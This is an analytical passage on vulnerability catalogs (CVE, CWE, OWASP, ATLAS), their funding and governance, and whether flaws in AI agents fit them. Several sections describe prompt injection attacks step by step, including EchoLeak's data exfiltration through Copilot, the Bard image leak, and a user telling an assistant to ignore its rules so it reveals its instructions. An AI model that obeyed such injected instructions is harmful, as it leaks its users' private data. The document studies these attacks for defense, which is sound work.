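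People using a large hierarchy are tempted to pick an entry near the top. Labeling a flaw "improper input validation" (CWE-20) is quick and rarely wrong, but a programmer learns very little from it. MITRE therefore marks entries as allowed, allowed with review, discouraged or prohibited for labeling real vulnerabilities. It discourages CWE-20 and the general entry for injection. It also discourages the entry for exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200), because analysts often use it for the harm a flaw caused instead of the mistake behind it. It prohibits categories, which only group other entries.

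These notes can't supply information that a report lacks. When a vendor says only that an attacker "could gain access", even a careful analyst may have no basis for choosing anything specific.

### The Top 25, from a survey to a formula

MITRE and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, published the first Top 25 list of dangerous programming errors in 2009. For the early editions, they asked experts to judge how common and how important each weakness was, much as OWASP does. After the 2011 list, the next edition came in 2019, when MITRE replaced the survey with a formula based on CVE records. The formula's severity figures come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10.

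For a weakness *w*, let *n* be the number of CVE records with that weakness and *c* their average CVSS score. The formula is:

F(w) = (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

S(w) = (c − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

Score(w) = 100 × F(w) × S(w)

F is the frequency, scaled so that the rarest weakness in the data has 0 and the most common has 1. S is the severity, scaled the same way using the lowest and highest CVSS scores. The following example uses invented figures, in which each weakness has between 1 and 4,001 records and CVSS scores range from 2 to 10.

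| Weakness | Records | Average CVSS | F | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,001 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50.0 |
| B | 2,001 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 43.8 |
| C | 401 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.975 | 9.8 |

Weakness A ranks first although its flaws are the mildest. Weakness C is nearly as severe as possible, yet it gets less than a quarter of B's score. Frequency usually affects the score more than severity does because it varies much more. One weakness may have a thousand times as many records as another, but their average severities may differ by only a few points. The rarest weakness always scores zero, however dangerous it is.

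Anyone can check MITRE's formula, and no voter can skew it toward a pet subject. But it measures what people report, which depends on where they look. For example, companies that search WordPress plugins publish many cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run hostile code in a visitor's browser through a web page, and this raises that weakness in the ranking. OWASP's leaders avoided some of this effect by giving records only a quarter of the weight in their 2026 list. Prompt injection has so few records that it couldn't have stayed first under MITRE's formula.

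Vague labels also distort the ranking. In 2019, CWE-119, a broad class of memory errors, ranked first, and improper input validation ranked third. CWE-119 fell to fifth the next year because MITRE's analysts had relabeled many records with more specific weaknesses.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

MITRE's formula needs a severity score and a weakness label for each flaw, and for many years most of these came from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. The NVD copies every CVE record, and its analysts then add a CVSS score, a CWE label and a machine-readable list of affected products. Many companies' scanners rely on this information.

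In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced this work. By May, according to the security company VulnCheck, NIST had left more than nine-tenths of the records received since the slowdown unanalyzed. NIST hired a contractor and aimed to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed the date. In March 2025 it reported that its analysts were again working as fast as before the slowdown. But submissions had risen 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing.

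The CVE Program had met the same problem with its Board, a small group that worked carefully on every record until there were too many. The program then spread the work of naming flaws across hundreds of organizations, but left much of the work of describing them to NIST. CNAs can add severity scores, weakness labels and product names to their own records, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began adding some of this information in 2024. This reduces the dependence on NIST but brings back the unevenness that a single team of analysts had partly hidden.

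A backlog distorts a ranking mainly when it affects some weaknesses more than others. In the example above, halving every count would leave the order unchanged. But if half of weakness B's records were still waiting for labels and the other weaknesses' records were all labeled, B's score would fall from 43.8 to 21.9. Analysts help defenders by working first on flaws that criminals are already exploiting, but this also changes which weaknesses seem common.

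### The near-lapse of April 2025

The US government has always been CVE's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. CISA pays for both CVE and CWE through a contract with MITRE. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the CVE Board that the contract was about to expire. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that, under MITRE's plans, the website would stay up but nobody would add new records after April 16.

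CISA extended the contract at the last minute, and the program continued without interruption. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months* describes the extension as an option in a contract worth $57.8 million that could run until March 2026.

CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, Matt Hartman, later wrote that there had been "no funding issue", only a matter of contract administration. That is hard to reconcile with what MITRE's Yosry Barsoum said at the time, that CISA had identified incremental funding to keep the program running. Either way, a delay in one office nearly stopped a service that companies around the world depend on.

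The contract is small compared with how much depends on it. The Record reports that it supported the CVE website and about a dozen analysts. The CNAs write most of the records at their own expense, but they need someone to keep the shared systems working and settle disputes.

Within days, people were proposing alternatives. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported that a member of the CVE Board had announced a nonprofit to take over MITRE's work. Luxembourg's computer incident response center launched a decentralized system called GCVE. Each organization that joins GCVE receives its own number and includes it in the identifiers it issues, so no central body has to allocate identifiers. GCVE reserves the number 0 for existing CVE identifiers, so they keep their meaning in the new system.

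GCVE would keep working if any one organization closed. But its numbering doesn't prevent two organizations from naming the same flaw separately, and someone would then have to match the names. The European Union was more cautious. Its vulnerability database, which opened in May 2025, has its own identifiers but is based on CVE's, so users can still move between the two.

VulnCheck found a simpler precaution and reserved blocks of CVE identifiers in case the program stopped issuing them.

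### Who pays and who decides in late 2026

CVE's funding is no longer in immediate danger. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract and that, according to its sources, CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. Previously, it competed with other projects for leftover money. But outsiders can't tell how durable the arrangement is, because MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a CVE Board member who repeatedly asked for it.

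The Board has 24 seats, including three held by CISA, but it is mostly advisory. MITRE, which runs the program, makes the final decisions on operations. Tod Beardsley, a member since 2017, writes for the security company runZero that he is "desperate" for authority to make MITRE improve its website and demand better data.

Mann and Christey foresaw some of this trouble in 1999, when they wrote that a consortium or a commercially neutral party should maintain the list because vendors with competing interests would need someone to settle conflicts. MITRE is neutral in that sense, since it sells no scanners. But Mann and Christey were writing about rival companies and did not consider what would happen if a neutral operator had only one customer.

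CISA argues that it should keep leading CVE because it is accountable to the public, whereas private owners would face conflicts of interest and put shareholders first. That is a fair argument against handing CVE to a security vendor, but a weak argument against the CVE Foundation, which has no shareholders. The Foundation's founders proposed that CISA remain as one of several contributors. Since the new contract, founder Pete Allor has suggested that working with the existing program may make more sense than replacing it.

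Europe has taken on more of the CVE program's work without leaving it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, became a Root in November 2025. By August 2026 it supervised 20 CNAs, 12 that it had recruited and eight that it had taken over from MITRE. Its operations chief, Hans de Vries, explained the concern in Nextgov/FCW's *EU wants to support bedrock cyber vulnerability program, top official says* (2026): "We cannot build on one contract alone." Some Europeans would go further, and CSO Online reports that discussions have begun about changing an EU law on product security to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE's.

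Members of the U.S. House proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would put CVE in law for the first time. By Beardsley's account, it would place the program under CISA, limit the Board to 15 members, and let CISA's director appoint those in rotating seats. Money for CVE would remain available until spent instead of expiring with the budget year. The amendment also calls for a ten-year plan to modernize CVE and the NVD. On June 30, 2026, the House rejected the rule for debating the bill, so members did not vote on the amendment at that stage.

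Beardsley likes the promise of stability but worries that other countries might build their own systems if CVE openly became a US government function, though he notes that foreign governments cooperate happily with NASA. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports CISA officials' warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt.

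The CVE program will have to adapt quickly, because AI is helping researchers find flaws much faster. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, reports more than 67,000 new records by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, about twice the total for 2025. The forecast looks cautious, because the program was already publishing about 260 records a day and would need only about 270 a day for the rest of the year to reach it.

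More reports are useful only if someone can check, describe and act on them. In September, CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era", with proposals on governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon told Starks that the plan was more a basis for a framework than a framework. She also said the program could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but doesn't publish the results. Alrich pointed out that the plan would not fix the missing software identifiers.

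Other parts of the system are changing too. In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernizing the NVD (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*). The government is also setting up Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate the handling of flaws found with AI. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the official promises were overblown, but said the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's vulnerability response, was leaving and would start a new job in November.

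### Lessons for newer catalogs

**Names should be separate from classifications.** CWE grew from about 290 types to 956 weaknesses without changing any CVE identifiers, because those identifiers don't encode the kind of flaw. Newer catalogs often put the classification into the name. The ATLAS number AML.T0115.002 shows that a technique belongs under AML.T0115, so MITRE has to renumber the technique if it moves to another parent. OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so an entry's number changes whenever a new vote changes its rank. Anyone who cites an entry has to give the year as well.

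**Catalogs should publish their rules for splitting and merging entries.** The Linux kernel's developers showed how much one organization's way of counting can change a total. Cisco's count of the threats to MCP also differs greatly from that of Shen and colleagues, who at least stated their rule for merging. Published rules give people a basis for correcting one another, though the CNAs have found that rules don't make everyone count alike.

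**One list can have several views.** Vendors in 1999 wanted to sort flaws in ways that CVE couldn't support, and CWE later served many readers with one set of entries. A catalog of attacks on agents could likewise let developers sort the same entries by component and investigators sort them by the attacker's goal. But someone has to update every view when the entries change, and views can only rearrange entries of the same kind.

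**Maintenance needs funding.** The NVD's analysts returned to their old speed and still fell behind, so a level budget isn't enough when reports are increasing. The near-lapse in funding showed that the source of the money matters as well as the amount. Catalogs for agents already share some of this risk, because MITRE runs ATLAS as well as CVE and CWE, and serious trouble there could affect all three.

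## Whether agent flaws belong in CVE and CWE

Companies already act on CVE and CWE, which gives them one large advantage over the catalogs written for agents. When a new CVE record appears, scanners start looking for the affected version, and the teams that run the product know which patch to install. According to MITRE, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit identifies each one by its CVE record. A 2021 directive ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. Anyone building a new system for agents would have to persuade scanner vendors, software companies and regulators to support it in the same way.

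In *No CVE, No Problem*, the security company Zafran argues that AI-specific problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack such identifiers. Zafran has a commercial interest in vulnerability management, but its argument is sound wherever a fix exists, as it does for a large share of the flaws in agent software.

### An ordinary flaw in agent software

Flowise is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting blocks, called nodes, on a screen. One node connects an agent to an outside MCP server, using settings that the user types in. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), Flowise passed those settings to a JavaScript function that runs text as code, without checking them first. Anyone who could submit settings could therefore run their own code with the full privileges of the Flowise server.

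The attack works without deceiving a model. The record labels the flaw as code injection (CWE-94), a mistake programmers were making long before language models existed. The developers fixed it in version 3.0.6. GCVE's database marks the flaw as exploited from April 10, 2026, almost seven months after the advisory. A company that had searched its software for version 3.0.5 in September 2025 and installed the update would have been safe by then.

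OWASP counted the Flowise attacks among the agent incidents of early 2026, according to Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026 Agent Security Taxonomy*. It also counted a supply chain attack that reached AI laboratories through the LiteLLM software, and an indirect prompt injection against the AI features of Grafana, a monitoring product. Of these, only the Grafana attack depended on a model reading hostile text. In *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, MITRE likewise finds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software.

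### How CWE has taken in language models

MITRE has added three weaknesses for generative AI since 2024. All three are at the base level, the same as SQL injection.

| Entry | Added | Mistake it covers | Use for labeling real flaws | CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1426 | July 2024 (version 4.15) | Failing to check what a model generates against the product's security, content or privacy policy | Discouraged | 3 |
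| CWE-1427 | November 2024 (4.16) | Building prompts so that the model can't tell outside input from the developer's instructions | Allowed | 29 |
| CWE-1434 | September 2025 (4.18) | Choosing model settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Allowed | No clear example when MITRE added it |

A working group wrote the first entry, *CWE-1426*, in June and July 2024, and its leaders preferred to publish early and improve the entry later. MITRE warns in the entry that the text may still change and that analysts could apply it to the wrong flaws. MITRE also describes prompt injection as an attack that works against many different weaknesses, and suggests labeling most cases as command injection (CWE-77), or as code injection if a product runs the model's output as code.

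MITRE compares many of these cases to "second-order" SQL injection, in which a program stores hostile text safely and later puts it into a query. Here the hostile text passes through a model before it reaches the vulnerable component. In one of MITRE's examples, a library prompts a model to write charting code and then runs the output, so an attacker who can influence the prompt can run any Python code. The developer may not be able to prevent the prompt injection, but can change the library so that it doesn't run unchecked code.

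CWE-1427 came from Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian, with comments from the same working group. It sits under command injection and lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term. But MITRE's *CWE-1427* states that a different weakness may be the root cause in cases of jailbreaking, or when the prompt includes third-party content that the product should not have trusted. The second exception covers much indirect prompt injection, the form that matters most for agents.

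CWE-1434 is the oddest of the three because it defines a weakness by how often bad output occurs. MITRE's *CWE-1434* gives the example of a coding assistant with its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, at 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. This makes the assistant more likely to recommend a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker who guesses the invented name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for someone to install it. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 makes such recommendations rarer but doesn't rule them out, and MITRE concedes that nobody can work out the best value in advance.

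In April 2026 MITRE gathered these entries into a view for AI products, along with an older entry about altered images or sounds that fool recognition systems. The other 13 of the view's 17 weaknesses are general, such as missing authorization. CWE version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses in October, but MITRE's list of changes shows no new member in the AI-specific group. So for now, CWE treats AI security mostly as ordinary software mistakes in AI products.

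### How analysts use the new entries

In mid-November 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page run by Luxembourg's incident response center, listed 29 CVE records with the label CWE-1427. That is about one for every 4,000 of the roughly 115,000 CVE records published between January 2025 and mid-September 2026. CVE had about 327,000 records in total in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), but most of them are older than the label, so the recent records are a fairer comparison.

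The number of CVE records labeled as prompt injection is a poor measure of how common the flaw is, because analysts can label the same flaw as command injection or code injection, and MITRE has at times told them to. It does show that two years after MITRE created the prompt injection entry, people who search CVE by that label will miss many of these flaws.

The records themselves are more informative than the total. The following examples come from CIRCL and from GCVE's page on the same weakness.

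| Product | What an attacker could do | Fixed version in the record |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Insert text into an agent's instructions and cause commands to run in other users' names | 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Use a crafted prompt to pass a hidden setting from one tool to another, which skipped the user's approval | 0.8.5 |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix | Get hostile text into the prompt through the function that finds documents for the agent | 2.53.0 |
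| MoviePilot | Plant text on a web page that leads the model to run commands on the host computer | None |
| OpsTree REMS | Ask the chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions | None |

In the first three cases the vendor changed ordinary code, and customers can check the version number to see whether they have the fix. In Amazon's case, which is typical, a tool for running Python was supposed to require a person's confirmation first, but a second tool could pass it a setting that disabled this step. Amazon could fix this without a model that can resist every hostile prompt.

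A developer could fix MoviePilot in much the same way. Its command tool has a setting to confirm dangerous commands, but the model fills in that setting itself, so a deceived model can approve its own request. The developer could require a person to confirm those commands instead.

The REMS record is harder to defend. A logged-in user told the assistant to ignore its rules, and the assistant disclosed its instructions. The record rates the severity as medium, and the only further harm it mentions is that the instructions could help with later attacks. VulnCheck, rather than the product's maker, assigned the identifier. Another CNA might well have decided that a chatbot repeating its instructions is not a vulnerability.

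The label for unchecked output has fared worse. GCVE lists three records under *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, all from 2025. One concerns the workplace chat program Mattermost. According to the record, its agents plugin failed to enforce access permissions, so users could find out when others had read a channel. That sounds like missing authorization and seems to have little to do with generated output. Since one of the three labels is doubtful, MITRE was probably right to discourage the entry's use.

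### What CVE requires, and what the program has said

Under the CVE Program's rules, a vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules don't exempt AI, and a CVE Numbering Authority may not refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology involved. The rules also don't require a patch, so MoviePilot and REMS could get identifiers without one. A flaw in a service that runs only on the vendor's own servers can also qualify, as EchoLeak did.

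Some cases are easy to decide under this definition. The Flowise flaw qualifies because Flowise is a product, the unchecked settings were a weakness, and an attacker could take over the server. A user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon may get a dangerous answer, but that doesn't qualify because nobody has read private data, altered anything or interrupted the service.

Agents are a borderline case because a deceived agent can leak or delete data, but people disagree about whether the product contains a weakness or is simply using a model that behaves as models normally do.

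The CVE Program set up a working group on AI in August 2024 to give CVE Numbering Authorities clearer guidance. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group drafted a playbook on when to assign identifiers, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. It told the Board that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. Board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. The program published a post on AI-related identifiers in February 2025.

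Each CNA still has considerable discretion within its scope. OpenAI is the CNA for its own products, and its policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers technical flaws that outsiders report and that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. An attack that makes an OpenAI agent send out a user's files could meet that test, but a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text probably would not.

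More recently, the program has been preoccupied with AI tools that find flaws in all kinds of software. More than 700 people registered for its July 2026 forum on these tools, and participants said their workload had risen sharply and would be difficult to sustain (CVE Program, 2026). This is a practical reason to be cautious about adding a large new class of records, especially one whose reports are hard to reproduce.

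### The case against

NVIDIA sets out the opposing view in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It accepts that adversarial prompts, poisoned training data and leaks from models look like vulnerabilities, but argues that they don't fit CVE's definition. NVIDIA publishes models, so it benefits if CVE identifiers aren't assigned to them. However, it also publishes frameworks for running models, and its rule would still allow CVE records for those.

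The first difficulty is identifying versions. A company that offers a model over the internet can change it at any time, and customers may have no way to tell which version they used last week. It can also be hard to tell one flaw from another. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak, the company trains the model to refuse it, and a reworded prompt then works. It isn't clear whether this is a new flaw or the old one badly fixed. CVE's usual test, whether a developer could fix one flaw without fixing the other, doesn't give a stable answer.

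The number of affected products also makes it hard to assign CVE identifiers to agent flaws. A single identifier worked for Log4Shell because each affected product could update to a fixed version of the library. If CVE issued one identifier for prompt injection in a popular model, scanners would indefinitely flag every application that uses the model. An application that can only summarize text would get the same alert as one that can make payments. Giving each application its own identifier would avoid this but create thousands of nearly identical records.

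David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The argument is about defenses, not identifiers, but it also matters for whether prompt injection belongs in CWE. A weakness in CWE is supposed to be a mistake that a developer could have avoided. If a model can't keep data and instructions apart, no developer who feeds it outside text can fully avoid prompt injection.

CWE-1427 is hard to reconcile with that. MITRE rates "proper sanitization" of user input as highly effective against the weakness. The entry's example is a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. An attacker adds a request for a poem about parrots to one of the entry numbers, and the chatbot writes one. The fix is to accept only input made up of "CWE", a hyphen and digits.

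That fix works completely because the input has a fixed form that cannot contain a sentence. An email assistant has to accept sentences, and no pattern can admit every legitimate email and reject every malicious one. The "high" rating therefore holds for a narrow set of applications and would mislead the developers of most agents.

A second demonstration uses a joke-telling assistant with a secret token in its instructions. MITRE first adds an instruction never to repeat the token and judges the risk "significantly mitigated". It then points out that the developer could leave the token out altogether. Only the second change is a fix in David C's sense, because the model can't reveal a token it never received.

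MITRE has since offered a reply of sorts in its notes on the AI view. It argues that the line between control and data matters less for CWE than many people in AI assume, because CWE describes insecure behavior, whether that comes from design, code, configuration or training data. That is a fair defense of having an entry, but it doesn't help a developer who looks up the entry to find out what to change.

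David C also worries that language models will repeat the history of SQL injection. In David C's account, those attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites and few had dealt with the risk, and better defaults came only after a decade of data leaks. Companies are now building language models into most applications, and David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. That advice doesn't fit well in a CVE record, where the usual remedy is to update.

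### Testing a fix when behavior varies

A model may resist a hostile prompt 99 times and follow it the next time. This makes it hard to say when a vendor has fixed anything. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is:

P(no success) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attack still works 1% of the time after an update. A tester who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no success and may declare the flaw fixed. Getting that chance below 5% takes 299 attempts for just one wording of the attack. MITRE recommends running each test several times and repeating the tests whenever the model changes, which is right but takes a lot of testing.

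If a vendor cuts an attack's success rate to one in a thousand, an attacker who can send a thousand emails still has a 63% chance that at least one will work.

A flaw can qualify for CVE even if it appears only some of the time. CVE has for years recorded race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, though the flaw may appear only once in thousands of attempts. A programmer can usually remove a race condition by making one operation wait for the other, but a model's vendor can lower an attack's success rate without knowing whether it has reached zero. A "fixed version" field with only two possible answers is therefore a poor way to record a model's flaws. A success rate, listed with the date and number of attempts, would at least be accurate.

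### Other places to report a flaw

Several projects try to record what CVE leaves out. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a nonprofit, has its own identifiers and covers ethical and performance failures as well as security. It defines a vulnerability as a general way in which AI fails and a report as one documented example. Several reports can therefore support one vulnerability entry, which suits behavior that appears in only some tests. Zafran describes AVID as building a taxonomy of failures at different stages of development.

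Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Outside researchers would report problems in general-purpose AI on a standard form, the AI flaw report, and developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research. Their definition of a "flaw" isn't limited to security problems, so the weapon-making jailbreak would count. They also propose a coordinating center, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others, and a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed.

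MITRE's AI incident sharing, which began in October 2024, collects reports of events, not flaws. Contributors receive anonymized accounts of other contributors' incidents. A company can report that an agent deleted its data without having to show that any product was defective or to tell its customers.

AVID, MITRE's incident sharing and the flaw report all lack a public record of use that comes close to CVE's. AVID's collection is tiny compared with CVE's hundreds of thousands of records, and scanners are built around CVE identifiers. Companies take part in MITRE's incident sharing because it is confidential, so outsiders can't judge its volume. The flaw report depends on developers agreeing to accept it. CVE faced the same difficulties in 1999, but these newer efforts must also compete with CVE, which gets most of the attention.

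In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, Palo Alto Networks agrees that poisoning and evasion attacks on models fall outside CVE today, but sees a need to link the existing system for sharing vulnerabilities with newer efforts to catalog AI risks. In the CVE Program's own forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE information should show how vulnerabilities combine, because a single flaw often doesn't explain an attack. That would help with agents, since attacks on them usually combine hostile text, a broad permission and a missing check.

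### Surrounding software and the model itself

Few dispute that flaws in the software around a model belong in CVE and CWE. NVIDIA, the CVE working group and MITRE all place most of the practical problems in that software, and the GitLab, Amazon and Flowise records show the CVE system handling such flaws as intended. A vendor that refused to assign an identifier to one because "AI" was involved would break the CVE program's rules.

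The best test of whether a model flaw should get an identifier is whether the owner of an affected system could find the problem and do something about it. A model file that anyone can download has a name and a fingerprint. If someone publishes a copy with a hidden backdoor, a company can search its computers for that file and replace it, as it would a bad software package. An identifier would be useful there even though the fault is in the model's weights rather than in its code. Every current model also has some tendency to follow hostile instructions, but for that flaw the owner has nothing to search for and no clean copy to install.

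This test is hardest to apply to permissions. An email assistant that reads messages from strangers and can also send mail may leak data even if no check fails. MITRE's AI view lists "excessive agency" as another name for running with unnecessary privileges (CWE-250), so a CNA could register the permission as the flaw without mentioning the model. The vendor can answer that the permission is necessary because customers bought the assistant to send mail.

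## Why one attack gets different names in different catalogs

In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, published three years before CVE opened, Bishop and Bailey (1996) found that one flaw could have several correct labels. They wanted each security flaw to have exactly one place in a classification tree, just as two zoologists who classify the same species should put it in the same family and genus. They tried to place two flaws in three existing schemes, two from 1970s studies of operating systems and one from the 1990s. Each flaw fitted several places in every scheme. The place an analyst chose depended on how closely the analyst looked and on which part of the system the analyst took as the point of view.

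The internet worm of 1988 shows how one attack can get different names. It spread partly by sending an overlong message to a Unix program that reported who was using a computer. The message ran past the space set aside for it, which caused the computer to run the worm's code. Someone studying the program would call the flaw a missing check on the length of the input. Someone studying the operating system would say that the computer should not have run data as code, and a language designer might blame a library function that reads input without a limit. All three descriptions are right, and each suggests a different repair.

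Bishop and Bailey wanted each flaw to belong to only one class, partly so that people could count the flaws in each class and use the counts to help decide where to focus their effort. When analysts can choose among several classes for the same flaw, the counts partly reflect the analysts' habits. OWASP had this problem with its 7,714 records, where a classifier that favored consequences over causes would have ranked prompt injection lower.

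The argument applies even more strongly to agents, because an attack on an agent passes through more parts. An analyst can classify the same attack by what happens in the model, the scaffolding, a tool, the memory store or the program that displays the answer. Better-chosen classes probably wouldn't solve this, because flaws lack the ancestry that settles many disputes about how to classify species.

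*Vulnerabilities Analysis* (Bishop, 1999) later broke each vulnerability into small "primitive conditions". Two analysts can then agree on the conditions behind a flaw even if they disagree about its class. Bishop hypothesized that preventing these conditions would also prevent undiscovered vulnerabilities.

The 1996 critique counts against a scheme that puts one flaw in two categories, but not against two catalogs that classify different things. Following one attack through all the catalogs helps tell these cases apart.

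### One email in six catalogs

Aim Labs, the research team of the startup Aim Security, found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Fortune (2025) reported it on June 11 as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim doesn't have to click anything.

The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later retrieves that email while answering a question, the model reads the instructions along with everything else. It collects sensitive data that the employee is allowed to see and puts it in the web address of an image. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the data out in the request. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attack got past a filter for injected instructions and used a link format that Copilot's link removal missed. It then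 sent the data through a Microsoft Teams service that the security policy allowed.

The table groups the entries that apply to EchoLeak by what each one describes. Most placements are based on the entries' definitions, and a publisher might place them differently. The quoted words in the last row come from the CVE description, as reproduced by Aviatrix, a cloud security company.

| Catalog | Cause | Technique | Consequence | Product flaw |
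|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for LLM applications (2026) | Improper output handling | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure | – |
| OWASP list for agents | – | Agent goal hijack; tool misuse and exploitation | – | – |
| MITRE ATLAS | – | Indirect prompt injection; LLM data leakage; LLM response rendering | Exfiltration, as the attacker's goal | – |
| NIST AI 100-2 | – | Indirect prompt injection | Loss of privacy, as the attacker's goal | – |
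| CWE | Command injection (CWE-77) or unsafe prompt building (CWE-1427) | – | Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200), a label MITRE discourages | – |
| CVE | "AI command injection" | – | "disclose information over a network" | CVE-2025-32711 |

Entries in different columns describe different things about an attack, so they can't contradict each other. "Prompt injection" and "sensitive information disclosure" both apply to EchoLeak, since the first describes the method and the second describes the result. An administrator can use the CVE identifier to find out which flaw Microsoft fixed, while an analyst can use the ATLAS techniques to see which actions to look for.

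The different names in the technique column also make the catalogs seem to disagree more than they do. OWASP's "prompt injection" is a broader category that includes the indirect prompt injection in ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. LLM data leakage and LLM response rendering are later steps of the same attack, in which the model reveals the data and the image sends it out when it loads automatically. "Agent goal hijack" describes the injection's effect on the agent.

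The cause column contains a real disagreement about where the fault lies. Improper output handling puts it in the program that loaded the image. Command injection puts it in how Copilot passed text to another component, and CWE-1427 puts it in how Copilot built its prompt. It is hard to say whether MITRE's exception to CWE-1427 for untrusted outside content applies, because an assistant that summarizes email has to read email from strangers. Where the fault lies matters because a developer can stop a program from loading outside images, but nobody knows how to make a model ignore every hostile instruction.

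Analysts can avoid this dispute by using Bishop's conditions. Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to a "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. The theft needs all three, so removing any one of them stops it, whichever one an analyst calls the root cause. The way to send data out is the most practical one to remove, because Copilot would be of little use without private data and anyone can send an employee an email.

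### Whether EchoLeak was new

The discoverers gave the attack another name, "LLM Scope Violation," and described it as a new exploitation technique in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. They disagree about whether the technique is new, so at most one of them can be right.

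An older case in ATLAS supports Willison. In November 2023, a researcher shared a Google document with hidden instructions for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. According to MITRE, Bard put the user's conversation in the address of an image and loaded the image automatically. Google's security policy allowed the request because the receiving script was on a Google-owned domain. EchoLeak had to get past more defenses, which made it more impressive research, but it used the same basic method and similarly took advantage of a trusted Microsoft service.

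Ravia's term, "scope violation", would still work well as the name of a cause. Checkmarx, a software security company, explains a scope violation as untrusted outside input that leads the AI to reveal privileged internal data. That explanation identifies the boundary that failed, which a designer needs to know. Using the term to name a technique, however, makes an old method look new.

People also disagree about how severe EchoLeak is. Checkmarx reports that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while Aviatrix lists 7.5. Both scores are possible under version 3.1 of the CVSS rules. Suppose an attack works over the internet, needs no password or action by the victim, and exposes highly sensitive data. It scores 7.5 if the harm stays within the flawed component. It scores 9.3 if the harm also reaches another component and the attacker can alter some data. Part of the gap may therefore depend on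 whether the scorer treats Copilot and the employee's files as one component or two.

Some differences are mistakes. Aviatrix labels EchoLeak as exploited in the wild, but MITRE's case study reports no evidence of that. Aviatrix also lists a user opening a malicious link as one of the attack's techniques, although EchoLeak is known for not needing a click. Errors like these would be easier to catch if each label linked to its evidence, but a better taxonomy wouldn't prevent them.

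### Comparisons by researchers and vendors

In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, a short paper for the information systems conference AMCIS, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) sorted 52 case studies from ATLAS into OWASP's ten risks for language model applications. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers choose the categories before sorting the material. They found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap.

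Unlike OWASP's list, ATLAS covers the attacker's preparation. MITRE divides the Bard attack into seven steps, and the first three (writing the prompt, finding a suitable web address and building a script to collect the data) take place before the attacker contacts the victim. A developer can do little about these three steps, so it makes sense for OWASP to leave them out, but an analyst who tracks attackers may find them useful.

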